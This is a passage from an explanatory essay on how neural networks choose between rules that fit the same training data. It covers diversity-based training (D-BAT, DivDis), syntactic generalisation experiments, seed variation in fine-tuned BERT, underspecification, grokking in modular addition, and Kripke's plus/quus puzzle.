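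How much D-BAT improved accuracy depended on the unlabelled images. On digits whose colour matched the label only in training, accuracy rose from 12.3% with ordinary training to 90.2% for the better of the two D-BAT networks. On digits stacked with cars and trucks, it rose from 50.0% to 73.3% when the unlabelled images came from the test distribution, but only to 58.0% when they showed other things, such as frogs and cats.

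*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) introduces a related method, DivDis, in which one network has several output "heads". Suppose the labelled photographs show cows on grass and camels on sand, and the unlabelled ones include cows on sand. All heads must fit the labels, but their predictions on the unlabelled photographs should be statistically independent of one another. One head may then follow the background and another the animal.

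Lee and colleagues chose independence over outright disagreement because two heads can disagree on every unlabelled input and still use the same cue. Their example is an "adversary" that copies a head on the labelled data and gives the opposite answer on every unlabelled input. DivDis therefore penalizes *mutual information*, which measures how much one prediction reveals about another. For two equally common classes, it is 1 bit whether two heads always agree or always disagree. It is zero if they are independent, as the background and animal rules are when all four combinations of background and animal are equally common.

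This rules out the exact opposite of the background rule, but not every grue-like rule. A head that followed the background but reversed its answer on an arbitrary half of the photographs, drawn evenly from both backgrounds, would also be independent of the background head. So the network's own bias must still be part of why a head learns to recognize animals.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirm in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* that the bias remains important. D-BAT did best when the misleading cue contradicted the intended one in every unlabelled image, and DivDis did best when the two cues agreed half the time. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points away from these conditions. When the cues agree half the time, disagreeing completely with the misleading rule means reversing it, and in their analysis D-BAT tends towards that reversed rule. Replacing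 the best combination of architecture and earlier training with the next best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. The researchers could also choose unlabelled data that made one architecture succeed and another do no better than chance, and other data that reversed the result. Using more than two hypotheses brought no meaningful improvement.

Unlabelled data can also leave the choice open when engineers adapt a finished network to new images. One common method adjusts some of the weights to make the network's predictions more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran this method five times on blurred photographs, each time with a different *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. The runs reached almost the same average uncertainty, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracies ranged from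 32.9% to 45.1%. Keeping several adapted versions and combining their predictions improved accuracy by about 1 to 4 percentage points in the main tests.

### Asking which concept was meant

When two predictors disagree about an input, a person can label it to show which is right. In the cow-and-camel example, one label for a cow on sand is enough to choose between the heads. DivDis selects the unlabelled inputs on which the heads differ most, and a person labels them. On the stacked digits and photographs, one label was enough to identify the better head.

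Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on pictures of birds, where every training picture of a waterbird had a water background and every landbird had a land background. DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble, a group of networks trained independently. With four labels from the new setting, it did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels. It needs few labels because training has already reduced the rivals to a short list.

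*Identifying ambiguous inductions*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, uses an old fable about a network trained to detect tanks to explain why it matters how a system chooses its questions. All the photographs with tanks were taken on sunny days and all those without on cloudy days, so the network learned to detect sunshine. Suppose the network now queries the user about the cases nearest its decision boundary. It might show random patterns of pixels at medium brightness. The user sees no tank and answers "no", and the network then requires a brighter image before it labels something a tank. A person looking at the same photographs might notice that tanks, sunshine and brightness all fit, and ask which one the user meant.

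*Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) describes the same failure in methods that request labels for inputs on which a single model is uncertain. If the model has learned a misleading cue, it can be confident and wrong on the inputs that would expose the error, so the method never requests labels for them. Two models that rely on different cues would disagree on those inputs even if both were confident. Arbital suggests, among other possibilities, blocking a concept the system has already learned and checking whether it can learn a substantially different one from the same examples. D-BAT and DivDis do something close to this.

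A reply on the Arbital page argues that a moderately sophisticated system could predict what a person would say about the two candidate concepts, so the hard part is getting it to ask. Another reply points out that a system may still be learning by induction who its user is and what the user wants, so it can't assume it already knows this when it faces an ambiguous example.

Sometimes a person can choose between predictors without labelling any new data. Lee and colleagues made heat maps showing which regions of a training image influenced each head. Both heads predicted the same label, but one used the digit and the other used the photograph. One training image was enough to choose a head because the experimenters knew which half they wanted it to use, which the training set alone could not settle.

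People can answer only some questions about which cue is the right one. An engineer can paint the corner of a photograph yellow and ask whether it still shows a cat. Lee and colleagues mention networks that detected a collapsed lung in X-rays by the thin drain doctors use to treat it. A radiologist can explain that the label referred to the disease, not the drain, and can look for patients who haven't been treated yet. But before T, nobody can label an emerald first observed after T. A person can say that the word on the training labels was "green" and not "grue", but this doesn't establish what colour the later emeralds will be.

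## Sentences that fit two rules: architecture, data and chance

The four image networks trained on stacked digits and photographs all relied on the digit. Networks trained on sentences that fit two grammatical rules agree with each other less often. Some learn one rule and some learn the other, even when they have the same architecture and training set.

A much-studied example is the English yes/no question. Speakers form one by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does" or "can", to the front, so "The zebra does chuckle" becomes "Does the zebra chuckle?" Two rules give this result. The *linear rule* moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. The *hierarchical rule* moves the auxiliary that belongs to the main verb, which requires knowing how the sentence divides into clauses.

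The rules agree whenever the main verb's auxiliary comes first, as in "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait". They can diverge when a clause attached to the subject contains its own auxiliary. In "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle", the first auxiliary is "don't", which belongs to "dance", while the auxiliary of the main verb, "chuckle", is "do".

| Rule | Auxiliary moved | Question |
|---|---|---|
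| Linear | don't | Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle? |
| Hierarchical | do | Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle? |

Only the hierarchical rule gives an English question, and the first word is enough to show which rule a network has followed.

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear questions on which the two rules diverge, yet all learners of English adopt the hierarchical rule. He concluded that humans have an innate bias towards rules based on clause structure. Other researchers dispute how rare such questions are. Experiments with neural networks avoid this dispute because researchers can leave those questions out of the training set.

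### Architectures that took different rules

In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020) trained networks on invented sentences with a vocabulary of 75 words. The network had to either copy each sentence or turn it into a question, depending on the last word of the input. Sentences with a clause attached to the subject appeared only among the copying examples, so every question in the training set fitted both rules.

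Most of the networks were *recurrent*, meaning that they process a sentence word by word and update a list of numbers, the hidden state, after each word. A second network then produces the output. McCoy and colleagues tried three designs for the update: the simple recurrent network (SRN), the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and long short-term memory (LSTM). They combined each design with two kinds of *attention*, which lets the second network use earlier hidden states, selected by location or by content. The table gives the percentage of diverging sentences for which the first word followed the hierarchical rule. Each figure is the median of 100 networks with different seeds.

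| Design | No attention | By location | By content |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRN | failed the ordinary test | 43% | 64% |
| GRU | 1% | 78% | 17% |
| LSTM | 2% | 5% | 1% |

With location-based attention, GRUs and LSTMs took opposite rules, although engineers often treat the two as interchangeable. McCoy and colleagues trace part of the difference to the range of values each network can store. A GRU keeps the numbers in its hidden state between −1 and 1, while an LSTM has a store without such limits. This makes it easier for the LSTM to count words and so track their positions, which is useful for the linear rule. When the researchers added limits to the LSTM, its score rose from 5% to 43%, and when they removed them from the GRU, its score fell from 78% to 54%.

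McCoy and colleagues also built a network that processes each sentence along its grammatical tree, and they gave it the correct tree for every sentence. It followed the hierarchical rule 99% of the time. A second task showed that only this network had a general preference for clause structure. The networks had to put sentences such as "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense, where agreement with the subject gives "swims" and agreement with the nearest noun gives "swim". All the recurrent networks that passed the ordinary test, including the GRU that had scored 78% on questions, chose the nearest noun almost every time. The tree network made the verb agree with the subject 94% of the time. When it was given incorrect trees, it scored 5% on questions and 7% on tenses, so its preference depended on the grammatical analysis people had supplied.

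A plain GRU and the tree network could each learn either rule. When the training questions fitted only one rule, both networks learned it and chose the right first word every time. Their architectural bias mattered only when the examples fitted both rules. A ReLU network, by contrast, cannot follow a sine wave forever, whatever examples it is trained on.

### Longer training and a different objective

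Transformers have no recurrent state and rely on many small attention units called heads. *Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) reported that they strongly preferred the linear rule. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, showed that earlier researchers had stopped training too soon. Engineers commonly stop when accuracy on held-out examples no longer improves, but here those examples also fitted both rules, so accuracy on them could not show a change from one rule to the other. When Murty and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps, average accuracy on questions where the rules diverge rose from under 40% at the usual stopping point to just under 90%. They called this *structural grokking*, naming it after a similar delay that others had seen in arithmetic tasks.

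Longer training didn't help every network. Murty and colleagues trained ten networks at each of five depths, from two to ten layers, each from a different random seed. At intermediate depths, most networks eventually passed 80%, but very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did.

*Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) found that the training objective also affects which rule a network learns. Earlier transformers had received a loss only for errors in the question they wrote. In *language modelling*, a network has to predict every word from the words before it, including those of the original statement. Ahuja and colleagues compared five objectives on five tasks, and only language modelling led consistently to the hierarchical rule. Transformers trained this way averaged about 75% on English questions over five seeds, some of which reached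 100%. A recurrent GRU also learned the hierarchical rule with this objective. The preferences that McCoy and colleagues measured therefore depend on the objective as well as the architecture.

It may seem odd that predicting the words of a statement should affect how a network forms questions. "Move the first auxiliary" is, after all, the shorter instruction. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a hierarchical account is simpler once it has to cover the whole sentence. They tested this on a simpler agreement task by comparing grammars according to the Bayesian formula

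p(G | D) ∝ p(D | G) · p(G).

The prior p(G) is lower for a grammar G with more symbols and rules. The likelihood p(D | G) is the probability that G generates the data D. The data were 120 sentence patterns, such as "determiner, singular noun, verb", that fitted both agreement rules. The table gives natural logarithms, so a total closer to zero is better.

| Grammar | Prior | Likelihood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
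| Hierarchical | −367 | −639 | −1006 |
| Linear | −619 | −616 | −1235 |
| A list of all 120 patterns | −4567 | −574 | −5141 |
| Any kind of word may follow any other | −58 | −2297 | −2355 |

The list fits the data best, with a log probability of 120 · ln(1/120) ≈ −574, because it gives each of the 120 patterns a probability of 1/120, but it is very long. The hierarchical grammar fits slightly worse than the linear one but needs only 38 rules instead of 63. Its total is 229 higher, which makes it about 10⁹⁹ times as probable as the linear grammar. Transformers trained on these patterns produced the hierarchical verb form nearly every time. With only 12 patterns, the loosest grammar had the best total, and the transformers favored neither rule.

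In this comparison, a grammar is simpler if it is shorter when written as rewriting rules. Ahuja and colleagues varied how heavily the prior penalizes extra symbols and rules, and the hierarchical grammar beat the linear one on the 120 patterns in all 49 combinations they tried. But they wrote all the grammars in the same general notation, so someone who doubts that notation can repeat Goodman's objection. They also describe the match between grammars and transformers only as a correlation and do not claim that a transformer contains such a grammar.

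Their study of the networks' internal parts complicates the attribution question. They took a partly trained transformer that followed the hierarchical rule on 30% of diverging questions and switched off selected attention heads without changing any weights. Switching off one set of heads left a smaller network that always followed the hierarchical rule, while switching off another left one that never did but still answered the ordinary questions correctly. Both smaller networks could be found inside the whole network for most of training, even as the whole network moved towards the hierarchical rule.

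### How the data mix settles or unsettles the choice

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, kept the question examples the same and changed only the sentences that the transformers had to copy. A *centre-embedded* sentence has a clause between its subject and verb, as in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". A *right-branching* sentence has the clause at the end. Without centre-embedded sentences to copy, none of the networks trained with 50 random seeds learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copying examples were centre-embedded, the networks strongly favoured that rule. Every network answered the ordinary test questions perfectly in both cases.

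Qin and colleagues explain this by what a network needs to predict the next word in each kind of sentence. In a right-branching sentence, each verb is close to its subject, so nearby words are enough to predict the verb's form. In a centre-embedded sentence, the network has to keep track of the main subject through another clause with its own verb.

Copying examples are consistent with both rules about questions. They resemble the emptied bags in Goodman's account of overhypotheses. Centre-embedded statements suggest that clause structure matters in this language, which gives a reason to expect that it matters in questions too. But only a learner that generalizes from statements to questions can use this evidence. The recurrent networks in the 2020 experiments also copied centre-embedded sentences, and most of them still adopted the linear rule.

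Mixing the two kinds of sentence made the outcome less predictable. Networks became much less likely to learn the hierarchical rule when just 1% of the copied sentences were right-branching. With mixed data, accuracy on diverging questions kept swinging between high and low during training for many seeds. The stable runs all ended at an extreme, some at 100% and the rest at 0%.

Variety in sentence structure also affected how the networks generalised. When the centre-embedded sentences had fewer than five different structures, networks applied the hierarchical rule only to structures like those they had copied. With about five to twenty structures, training was unstable, and with at least fifty it reliably led to the hierarchical rule. Qin and colleagues then made 99% of the copied sentences right-branching and varied the structures in the remaining 1%. Greater variety again led the networks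 to apply one rule generally, this time the linear rule.

They also criticize the Bayesian explanation. If transformers prefer the hierarchical rule because it is simpler, it is unclear why they learn the linear rule first, and why different seeds end up with different rules even though a Bayesian comparison of the grammars gives the same result for every seed.

### One hundred copies of BERT

These experiments used small networks and invented sentences. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, looked for the same variation in BERT, a transformer that Google had trained on a large body of text. They *fine-tuned* 100 copies of BERT, which means that they trained each copy further on a narrower task. The task was to label whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither, using labelled sentence pairs from a collection called MNLI.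 All the copies started from the same BERT weights. They differed only in the random starting weights of the small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

On ordinary MNLI examples, all 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer 93.1% of the time on average. McCoy and colleagues then used HANS, which tests whether a model relies on grammar or on word overlap. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", although the sentences contain the same words. A model that uses the grammar will answer "no", while one that only checks whether the words of the second sentence occur in the first will answer "yes". The table shows results for pairs of this kind, where the right answer is "no" and guessing would score 50%.

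| Pairs with shared words but no implication | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All such pairs | 5% | 55% | 28% |
| Subject and object exchanged | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Subject followed by a phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentences | 0% | 4% | 1% |

The overall mean is well below 50%, so most copies relied heavily on word overlap, though how heavily depended on the seed. But all the copies failed on passive sentences, and results were fairly consistent in five of the six main categories of HANS. Chance therefore decided some generalizations, while BERT's weights and the training data decided others. The copies were also only approximately rivals in the strict sense, because none was close to perfect even on ordinary examples.

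McCoy and colleagues conjecture that many different settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well, which makes the one that training reaches "essentially arbitrary". *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of the same 100 copies that supports this conjecture. The copies that handled word order relatively well and those that failed lay in separate basins, or low regions, of the loss. A network in one basin would have to pass through weights with a higher loss to reach the other.

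### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe the general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that score equally well on held-out examples from the training source. They distinguish this from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. In one such conflict, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged to be cancerous, and a network trained on photographs of the lesions could improve its test score by using the ink. One would expect every run to develop the same fault in a case like this, whereas the runs of an underspecified procedure differ.

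One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and D the average number of days a person stays infectious. At first nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow exponentially at the rate

β − 1/D.

With β = 0.5 and D = 4, early cases grow at a rate of 0.25 per day. The rate is the same with β = 0.3 and D = 20, so both pairs fit early case numbers equally well. But in the model, about 15% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair and about 53% with the second. If a program fits both β and D to early cases, its forecast depends on its starting value of D. Doctors can determine D by observing how long patients remain infectious, which is information from outside the training data.

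D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation among networks that recognize photographs. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, with different seeds. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on a much bigger collection of images. They tested all the copies on ordinary and altered photographs. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

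| Test photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |

For ResNet-50, the spread in scores was more than twenty times as large on pixelated photographs as on ordinary ones. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was at most weakly related to its score on altered ones, so choosing the copy that did best on ordinary photographs would hardly have helped.

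### An unplanned grue-like rule

More recent work shows that networks trained from different random seeds can learn different rules. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of brackets. In the training set, a string was either properly nested, such as "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify the training strings correctly by checking the nesting or by comparing the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules classify a string like "))((" differently, because it has equal numbers but is not properly nested.

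All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on ordinary strings. On strings where the two rules give different answers, most networks either counted or checked nesting. Networks with one layer never learned the nesting rule, while those with two or three layers could learn either rule, depending on the seed and other settings. Weight decay made counting more common in networks with one or three layers, but nesting more common in those with two. If weight decay favours the simpler rule, then the simpler rule was not the same at every depth.

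A third, smaller group of networks answered diverging strings by the first bracket alone, accepting those that began with "(" and rejecting those that began with ")". This rule would have failed on half of the incorrect strings in training, so the networks must have used a different one there. Much like the grue-like twin of the emerald network, they followed one rule on the kinds of input they had trained on and another on other kinds, though nobody had built this behaviour into them. Li and colleagues suspect that the networks learned the first-bracket rule early and later suppressed it only on ordinary strings. The behaviour appeared only in networks trained without weight decay, which fits the emerald example, where weight decay removed the unit that training never used.

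Li and colleagues could often predict which rule a network would follow from its attention on ordinary strings. If some of its attention heads distinguished the places where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones, the network usually followed the nesting rule on strings where the two rules gave different answers. But when the researchers switched these heads off, they found that some had made the network less likely to follow the nesting rule. A pattern inside a network can therefore be good evidence of which rule the network follows without causing it to follow that rule.

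### A distribution over rivals

These results suggest that it may be impossible to name one function that a given architecture will learn from a given training set. Inductive bias would then determine only a probability for each rival function, which is the share of seeds from which training reaches it. SRNs with content-based attention had a median score of 64% on diverging questions, but individual networks ranged from 17% to 90%. When scores cluster at 0% and 100%, an average of 75% may not describe any of the networks.

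Critics of entrenchment object that it makes induction depend on which words people happened to inherit. Dependence on a random seed is even more arbitrary. The record of "green" consists of expectations about objects, many of them correct, so someone could cite it to defend a prediction. Nobody could reasonably defend a prediction by citing a seed of 17 instead of 18, because that choice has nothing to do with grammar.

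The two accidents also have different effects. Members of a community share a vocabulary, so they tend to project in the same way. The 100 copies of BERT had the same training examples and the same earlier training, but they still projected differently. Goodman's rules would not give opposite predictions to two people with the same evidence and the same record of past projections. If that record favors neither of two hypotheses, the rules give no prediction, whereas a trained network still gives an answer. An engineer can discover that the choice was open by training several networks with different seeds and checking where they disagree.

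Agreement between networks trained from different seeds would show only that the choice of rule did not depend on the seed. Networks can agree and still be wrong, as all the copies of BERT were on passive sentences. McCoy and colleagues point out that people who learn the same language largely agree despite hearing very different sentences as children. The researchers suggest that networks may need stronger inductive biases, or training sets that cover more of the language, to become as consistent as people.

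### Would more data or longer training remove the variation?

Longer training appears to remove some of this variation, but not all of it. In experiments by Murty and colleagues, many networks that seemed to have settled on the linear rule later changed, though some seeds never did. Qin and colleagues found seeds that were still unstable late in runs of 300,000 steps, while other runs had settled firmly on the linear rule. Because that rule already fits every training question, error on those questions does not push such a network toward a different rule.

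Adding more questions that fit both rules cannot eliminate either, but questions that fit only the hierarchical rule eliminate the linear one. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 such questions to 100,000 ambiguous examples, the transformers reliably followed the hierarchical rule, and the researchers could no longer find a smaller network inside them that followed the linear rule. Ordinary text already contains some evidence of this kind. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) had to filter out sentences that supported the hierarchical rule to obtain ambiguous training data from Wikipedia. But such evidence, like an emerald from day T + 1, eliminates one rival and leaves others that fit the larger training set.

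Larger models sometimes vary less. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) took two sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, replaced some of each model's weights with random ones 80 times, and trained the resulting copies further on a mixture of news and multiple-choice exam questions. With 10% exam questions, the copies with half a billion weights split into a group that could hardly give a valid answer and a group that scored at least as well as guessing. The copies with 1.5 billion weights all scored around the level of guessing or better, and so did the smaller ones once exam questions made up more than 20% of the mixture. But further training can correct a copy that cannot answer in the right format, because it makes errors on the exam questions in its training set, whereas the linear rule produces no such errors on ambiguous questions. In the image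 experiments, the larger network varied less than ResNet-50 on pixelated photographs but more on photographs with altered contrast.

Two studies of language models trained from scratch also give mixed support. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs at five sizes, up to 410 million weights, and found that training followed much the same course whatever the seed, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much next-word predictions differ between models trained with different seeds. The predictions first became more alike, then diverged. Later they slowly converged again, faster in larger models and not at all in smaller ones. Agreement was also less reliable for infrequent words than for frequent ones. Average agreement can hide disagreement about rare constructions, just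 as the copies of BERT agreed on MNLI but differed when subjects and objects were exchanged.

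## Modular addition: reading the rule from the mechanism

In the grammar experiments, researchers inferred a network's rule mainly from how it answered questions on which the candidate rules give different answers. For one small arithmetic task, addition modulo 113, researchers have also recovered the rule from the network's weights. The answer to a + b in this task is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37.

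In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and tested it on the rest. Each of the roughly 8,900 unseen pairs could have any of 113 answers, so the number of functions that fit the training pairs has more than 18,000 digits. One of these functions is addition modulo 113. Many others are *memorizing* solutions, which give the right answers on the training pairs, as a lookup table would, and mostly wrong ones elsewhere.

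The network learned both kinds of solution, one after the other. Its accuracy quickly reached 100% on the training pairs but stayed low on the unseen pairs. After about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set), accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues, who first reported such delayed generalization, called it *grokking*. The grammar networks that changed rules late in training showed a similar delay.

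### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that the finished network places the numbers around circles and adds them by rotation. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let w = 2πk/113. The network represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point at angle wa. It then combines the two inputs according to the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),

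sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).

These give the point for the sum. A full turn leads back to the starting point, so the network doesn't need a separate step to find the remainder. Finally, it compares this point with the point for each possible answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

The result is 1 if c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds these results across five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and gives the answer with the highest total.

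For 100 + 50 with k = 14, each step of 1 moves the point by 14/113 of a turn. Leaving out whole turns, 100 lies at 44/113 of a turn and 50 at 22/113. Their sum is 66/113, the position of 37. But 45 scores almost as well at this frequency, because it is eight steps further on, or 112/113 of a turn. The other frequencies separate the two answers. The table treats all five frequencies as equally important, although the network weights them slightly differently.

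| Frequency k | Score for 37 | Score for 38 | Score for 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 | −0.42 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 | 1.40 |

Several kinds of evidence support this account. Only six of the 56 distinct frequencies were prominent in the network's representation of its inputs, and the later layers used five of those six. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Nanda and colleagues also used *ablation*, removing part of a computation and measuring the effect. The loss rose greatly when they removed any one of the five frequencies from the scores, and fell by 70% when they kept only those five.

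### Following the change of rule

Nanda and colleagues then used the five frequencies to study how the network changed during training. Their *restricted loss* keeps only these frequencies in the scores, so it falls as the adding mechanism becomes able to do the task alone. Their *excluded loss*, measured on the training pairs, removes these frequencies and rises when the network starts to rely on the adding mechanism even for pairs it had memorized. They used the two measures to divide training into three phases.

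| Phase | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | falls | stays high | stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | rises | begins to fall | stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

During the middle phase, the network's accuracy barely changed. It still got the training pairs right and most of the others wrong, but on the training pairs it gradually switched from memorizing the answers to adding. Its accuracy on the other pairs jumped only when the remains of the memorizing solution disappeared.

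However, both measures require knowing which frequencies matter, and Nanda and colleagues learned this from the finished network. They could explain the jump afterwards but had no general method for predicting when one would occur.

### Why adding replaces memorizing

By the time the network begins to add, it already answers every training pair correctly, so errors on those pairs cannot explain the change. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute the change to weight decay. Even when every answer is right, raising the scores of the right answers lowers the loss further. Higher scores need larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. Varma and colleagues call an internal mechanism a *circuit*, and one circuit is more *efficient* than another if it produces the same scores with smaller weights overall. Training can therefore lower the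 total loss by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

A memorizing circuit stores every training pair, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows. An adding circuit needs the same weights for 2,000 pairs as for 10,000. Memorizing should therefore be more efficient up to some critical training set size, and adding more efficient beyond it. The network generalizes late because the adding circuit takes longer to learn. Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation where training could adjust the strengths of two fixed lookup tables. The generalizing table took over late if it was more efficient but slower to strengthen. It never took over if it was less efficient, and there was no delay if both strengthened equally fast.

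They tested four predictions on real networks that learned addition modulo 113:

- **Efficiency.** The weights needed for a given score should grow with the training set for memorizing but not for adding. Networks trained on random answers, which they could only memorize, needed larger weights for larger sets. Networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric circuit did not.
- **Ungrokking.** A network that has learned to add should go back to memorizing if training continues on a small enough part of the table. Accuracy on the omitted pairs did fall from 100% to near zero, and the change was sharp as the size of the remaining set varied.
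- **Strength of weight decay.** The critical size depends on which circuit is more efficient, so stronger weight decay should not move it. The curves for different strengths almost coincided.
- **Semi-grokking.** Near the critical size, the circuits might coexist and give middling accuracy, although the theory didn't strictly require this. In at least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, accuracy rose late and was clearly still partial when training ended. One such run reached 83%.

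In ungrokking, the network lost the addition rule after its training set shrank, even though addition had fitted every example it had ever received, including those in the smaller set. By Goodman's measure, a person with that history would have a well-entrenched rule. The network lost the rule despite this past success because memorizing the remaining pairs took smaller weights.

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation has limits. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularization, but other researchers have observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar bias. They also found that efficiency varied considerably between seeds, perhaps because different sets of frequencies need different weights.

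Efficiency explains why training selects the addition rule, but it doesn't justify expecting that rule to hold for unseen pairs. If the researchers had filled the unseen part of the table with other answers, the training pairs would have been the same. Weight decay would still have produced the adding network, which would have been wrong on the unseen pairs.

### Two algorithms for the same table

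Rotation also appears in networks other than small transformers. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports both grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned to add using images instead of symbols. But networks can use the circles in more than one way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied addition modulo 59 and found two algorithms, which they called the *Clock* (the one described above) and the *Pizza*.

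The Pizza algorithm uses the midpoint between the two inputs on the circle. On a clock face with 0 in place of 12, the midpoint between 1 and 3 and the midpoint between 0 and 4 both lie in the direction of 2 from the centre. The midpoint between 10 and 6 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each possible sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

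The two algorithms give each answer c a different score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shows the weakness of the Pizza algorithm. If the inputs lie opposite each other, their midpoint is at the centre, and the network cannot work out the sum from it. On an ordinary clock this happens with both 1 and 7 and 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Because 59 is odd, no two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles with different spacings, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle is not on another.

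Zhong and colleagues compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was held constant. When they isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the Clock formula about 75%. With only one circle left, this network answered 32.8% of all pairs correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b. The ordinary transformer's accuracy did not depend on this difference.

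Which of the two algorithms a network learned depended largely on its architecture. The Clock has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible. The Pizza needs only absolute values, each of which two ReLU units can compute. When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the influence of attention, networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention before they switched. Some networks seemed to combine the two. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers that solved the whole task arranged the numbers in circles. The others used lines or more complicated curves that Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

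A perfect Clock network and a perfect Pizza network give the same answer to all 3,481 pairs, so they differ only in mechanism, like the emerald network with and without its two cancelling units. The experiment with a single circle showed how differently Clock and Pizza networks respond to damage.

### Plus and quus

A philosophical problem about people raises the question of whether any inspection could reveal a rule. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined a person who has never added numbers as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, this person answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always used "plus" to mean *quus*, where

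x quus y = x + y if both x and y are less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

On this view, 5 is the answer that agrees with the person's earlier use of the word. All the earlier sums fit both functions. The sceptic allows us complete knowledge of the person's past behaviour and state of mind, and asks what fact makes it true that the person meant plus.

The person might cite a rule for adding, such as putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them all. Dorst explains that the sceptic can reinterpret "count" just as they reinterpreted "plus". The person may always have meant *quount*, which is to count in the usual way unless one of the joined heaps has 57 or more marbles, and in that case to say "5". If the person gave another rule to define "count", the sceptic could reinterpret the words in that rule too.

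A natural reply, called *dispositional*, is that to mean plus is to be disposed to answer with the sum, even in cases that have never come up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out Kripke's three objections. First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too long for anyone to take in within a lifetime, so a person's dispositions fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for such numbers. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will say that 19 + 19 is 28. If dispositions fixed meaning, this person would be correctly computing some other function. Third, what a person meant should determine what they ought to say, but a disposition determines only what they will say.

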